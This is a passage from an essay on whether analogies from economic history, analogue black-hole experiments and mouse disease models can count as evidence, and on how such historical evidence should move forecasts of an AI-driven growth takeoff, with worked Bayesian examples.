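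Let E be the fact that growth sped up with industry. Forecasters already know this, so for them P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(H | E) = P(H), so the Industrial Revolution is not evidence for any hypothesis. If the hypothesis is new, someone who has never considered it also has no prior to revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to any special rule for raising probabilities without new evidence. He argues that a person who follows such a rule will accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

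One way out is to use analogies only to set priors. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought they help show which new hypotheses are serious enough to deserve a prior that later evidence could build on. Karnofsky's claim that a growth explosion is plausible fits this role well. But an analogy can do this only once for each hypothesis. Someone who has already given explosive growth a 20% chance partly because of the Industrial Revolution can't justify raising it to 30% by citing the Industrial Revolution again.

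Another option is to let people revise their priors without following any rule. Archaeologists often do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. In some cases it is hard to object to, because noticing a pattern is a kind of learning. A reader of Hanson's paper, for example, may have known every fact in it but never noticed that the speed-ups were of similar size. Van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply, since there is no rule to exploit, but without a rule nobody can say when a revision has gone too far.

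Nappo (2022), in *Confirmation by analogy*, is more hopeful about fitting analogy into the Bayesian account, and finds that the analogies that count as evidence on that account are largely the ones that meet Hesse's conditions. For the growth record, the question is then again whether the features that past transitions share with AI takeoff caused the past acceleration.

### Experiments on stand-ins

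The problem of old evidence disappears if someone can get new evidence from the source of the analogy. Physicists have tried this by using fluids to study black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off faint radiation, but it is far too weak to detect from Earth. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying fluids instead. If water runs down a drain faster than sound travels through it, no sound can escape, much as no light escapes from a black hole, and the equations for the sound and the light have the same form. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in a gas of extremely cold atoms.

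Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can be evidence about real black holes. Besides matching equations, they required independent reasons to think that the effect doesn't depend on what the system is made of, and they said it should appear in several different materials. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) treats this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result is informative about the systems researchers care about as well as the one they tested. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), which the three wrote with Stephan Hartmann, gives a Bayesian version of the argument. Under certain conditions, a single experiment can raise the probability of the black-hole model, and experiments on further materials raise it by less and less.

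Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this assumes its conclusion. The experiments can show that anything the equations describe will radiate, but an experiment on cold atoms can't settle whether the equations describe black holes. They imagine a philosopher who gives a 1% chance to the idea that anything organised like a human mind is conscious. On the Bayesian argument, each additional human this sceptic observes should make them more confident that the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious. The sceptic would rightly answer that observing humans doesn't test that idea.

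Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, disagree with both sides. They think these experiments are ordinary analogies of the kind Hesse described, and that ordinary analogies can provide evidence.

In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha (2022) finds that the Bayesian argument gets its force from already knowing that the two cases are linked. For example, someone tosses a coin out of sight, then puts a biased coin in each of two boxes. Both biased coins favour heads if the toss landed heads, and both favour tails if it landed tails. The person takes one box away, and you toss the coin from the other and get heads. If a biased coin lands on its favoured side three times in four, the chance that the missing coin favours heads rises from 50% to 75%. Your toss is evidence about the missing coin only because you knew that the two coins matched.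 If the person had chosen them separately, the chance would have stayed at 50%.

New findings about economic history avoid the problem of old evidence. For example, Bouscasse and colleagues used English wage records to date the start of productivity growth, which provided new evidence about the past. But that evidence bears on AI only if AI and the English economy are alike in the relevant respects, and further work on English records can't establish that they are.

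Bartha's examples show what would. In the nineteenth century the engineer William Froude worked out how to predict the drag on a ship from a small model. The two have to agree on

speed / √(length × gravity)

A 4-metre model moving at 2 metres a second has the same Froude number as a 100-metre ship moving at 10, so the ship's drag from waves and eddies is about 15,600 times the model's, which is the cube of the ratio of their lengths. The quantity λ + φ − 1 plays a slightly similar role in growth economics, because its sign determines whether automated research accelerates. Froude could choose the model's speed to make the two numbers match, but nobody can adjust England in 1750 to match AI. Anyone who has measured λ + φ − 1 for AI has already learned most of what they wanted from the comparison.

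Medical researchers have a method between these extremes. Spinal muscular atrophy is a human disease in which a gene fails and a backup gene only partly replaces it. Mice have no backup gene and never get the disease naturally, so researchers altered the mouse gene to resemble the human backup. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* counts the resulting experiments as good candidates for real evidence, because researchers already knew that mice and humans share most of their genes and could check the relevant gene in both.

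AI is easier to examine than a black hole because researchers can test current systems. But economists know far less about what AI shares with past economies than biologists know about what mice share with people.

### How far history can move a forecast

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Let the shared mechanism be that extra output pays for extra workers and inventors, and suppose the chance that AI has it is 0.3. If it does, the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.4 before looking at history. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1. The total is

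0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

Suppose the growth record then shows that economies with this mechanism accelerated more sharply than expected, which raises the 0.4 to 0.6. The total becomes

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

A large change in someone's belief about the mechanism moved the forecast by six percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities that AI shares the mechanism.

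| Chance that AI shares the mechanism | Chance of a fast takeoff before history | After history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The change is always the first column multiplied by 0.2. A person who thinks AI almost certainly lacks the mechanism can accept everything a historian says about farming and still barely change their forecast. Even with historical proof that the mechanism always brings a fast takeoff, someone who starts at 0.3 could go no higher than 0.37.

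Evidence about AI can change the forecast more than history did. Without any historical evidence, raising the chance of a shared mechanism from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the forecast from 0.19 to 0.28. History can also lower the forecast. If the weak response of England's population to income reduced the forecast given a shared mechanism from 0.4 to 0.3, the overall forecast would fall from 0.19 to 0.16.

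The objection about observing humans doesn't apply to this calculation, because the historical record changes only the chance of a takeoff given the mechanism. The 0.3 has to come from studying AI.

### Counting the same history twice

The example also assumes that the original 0.4 was estimated without historical evidence. In practice, that figure might come from a growth model, and economists estimate many of the parameters in such models from past growth. Someone who then raises the figure because growth has jumped before may be counting the same evidence twice.

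Counting the historical evidence twice can cause a large error. Raising a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the odds from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. If the 0.6 already includes the historical evidence and a forecaster applies it again, the odds become 27:8, a probability of 0.77. With a 0.3 chance that AI shares the mechanism, the forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.30, even though the forecaster has no new evidence.

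How much the historical evidence overlaps with the evidence already in a model depends on the model. The return to research of 0.32 comes from modern American data, so the arrival of farming is separate evidence from that number, but it may not be separate from the equation that uses it. A modeller who chooses an equation like Kremer's because it fits the long acceleration in population has already used the historical record, even if every parameter comes from recent decades.

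Forecasts that agree can have the same problem. If one person extends Roodman's curve and another uses a growth theory chosen because it produces a similar curve, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent results. One check is whether the model's forecast would have been different if the Industrial Revolution had never sped up growth. If so, the forecast already includes at least some of that evidence.

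### Testing models against the past

A safer use of history is to test the model. An economist can set the amount of work done by AI to zero, start the model in 1700 and see whether it produces slow growth before industry, then acceleration, then the steady growth of the last 150 years. Roodman's curve did poorly on a similar test when fitted only to data up to 1700. Even a short test can be useful. The fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, starts with too much growth in 2020.

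Reproducing past transitions is strong evidence for a model only if the modeller didn't use those transitions to build it. With enough adjustable parameters, almost any equation can reproduce two transitions. A match also favours one model over another only if the other model fails to reproduce the same events. Past data can't favour either of Jones and Tonetti's two slow forecasts over the other, because they differ only in whether AI ever does the last few tasks.

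Failed forecasts are more informative than successful ones because they can reveal a missing cause. The doomsday equation forecast too many people because it left out falling birth rates. An economic model built in 1760 that held land's importance constant would have forecast too little growth because it left out the effect of coal.

Anyone building a model of AI can use such cases to check whether the model allows for the same kind of surprise: a limit that disappears, a new shortage, or people who behave differently once they are richer. Past omissions have led to errors in both directions, so they are a reason to widen the range of forecasts, but not to move the whole range up or down.
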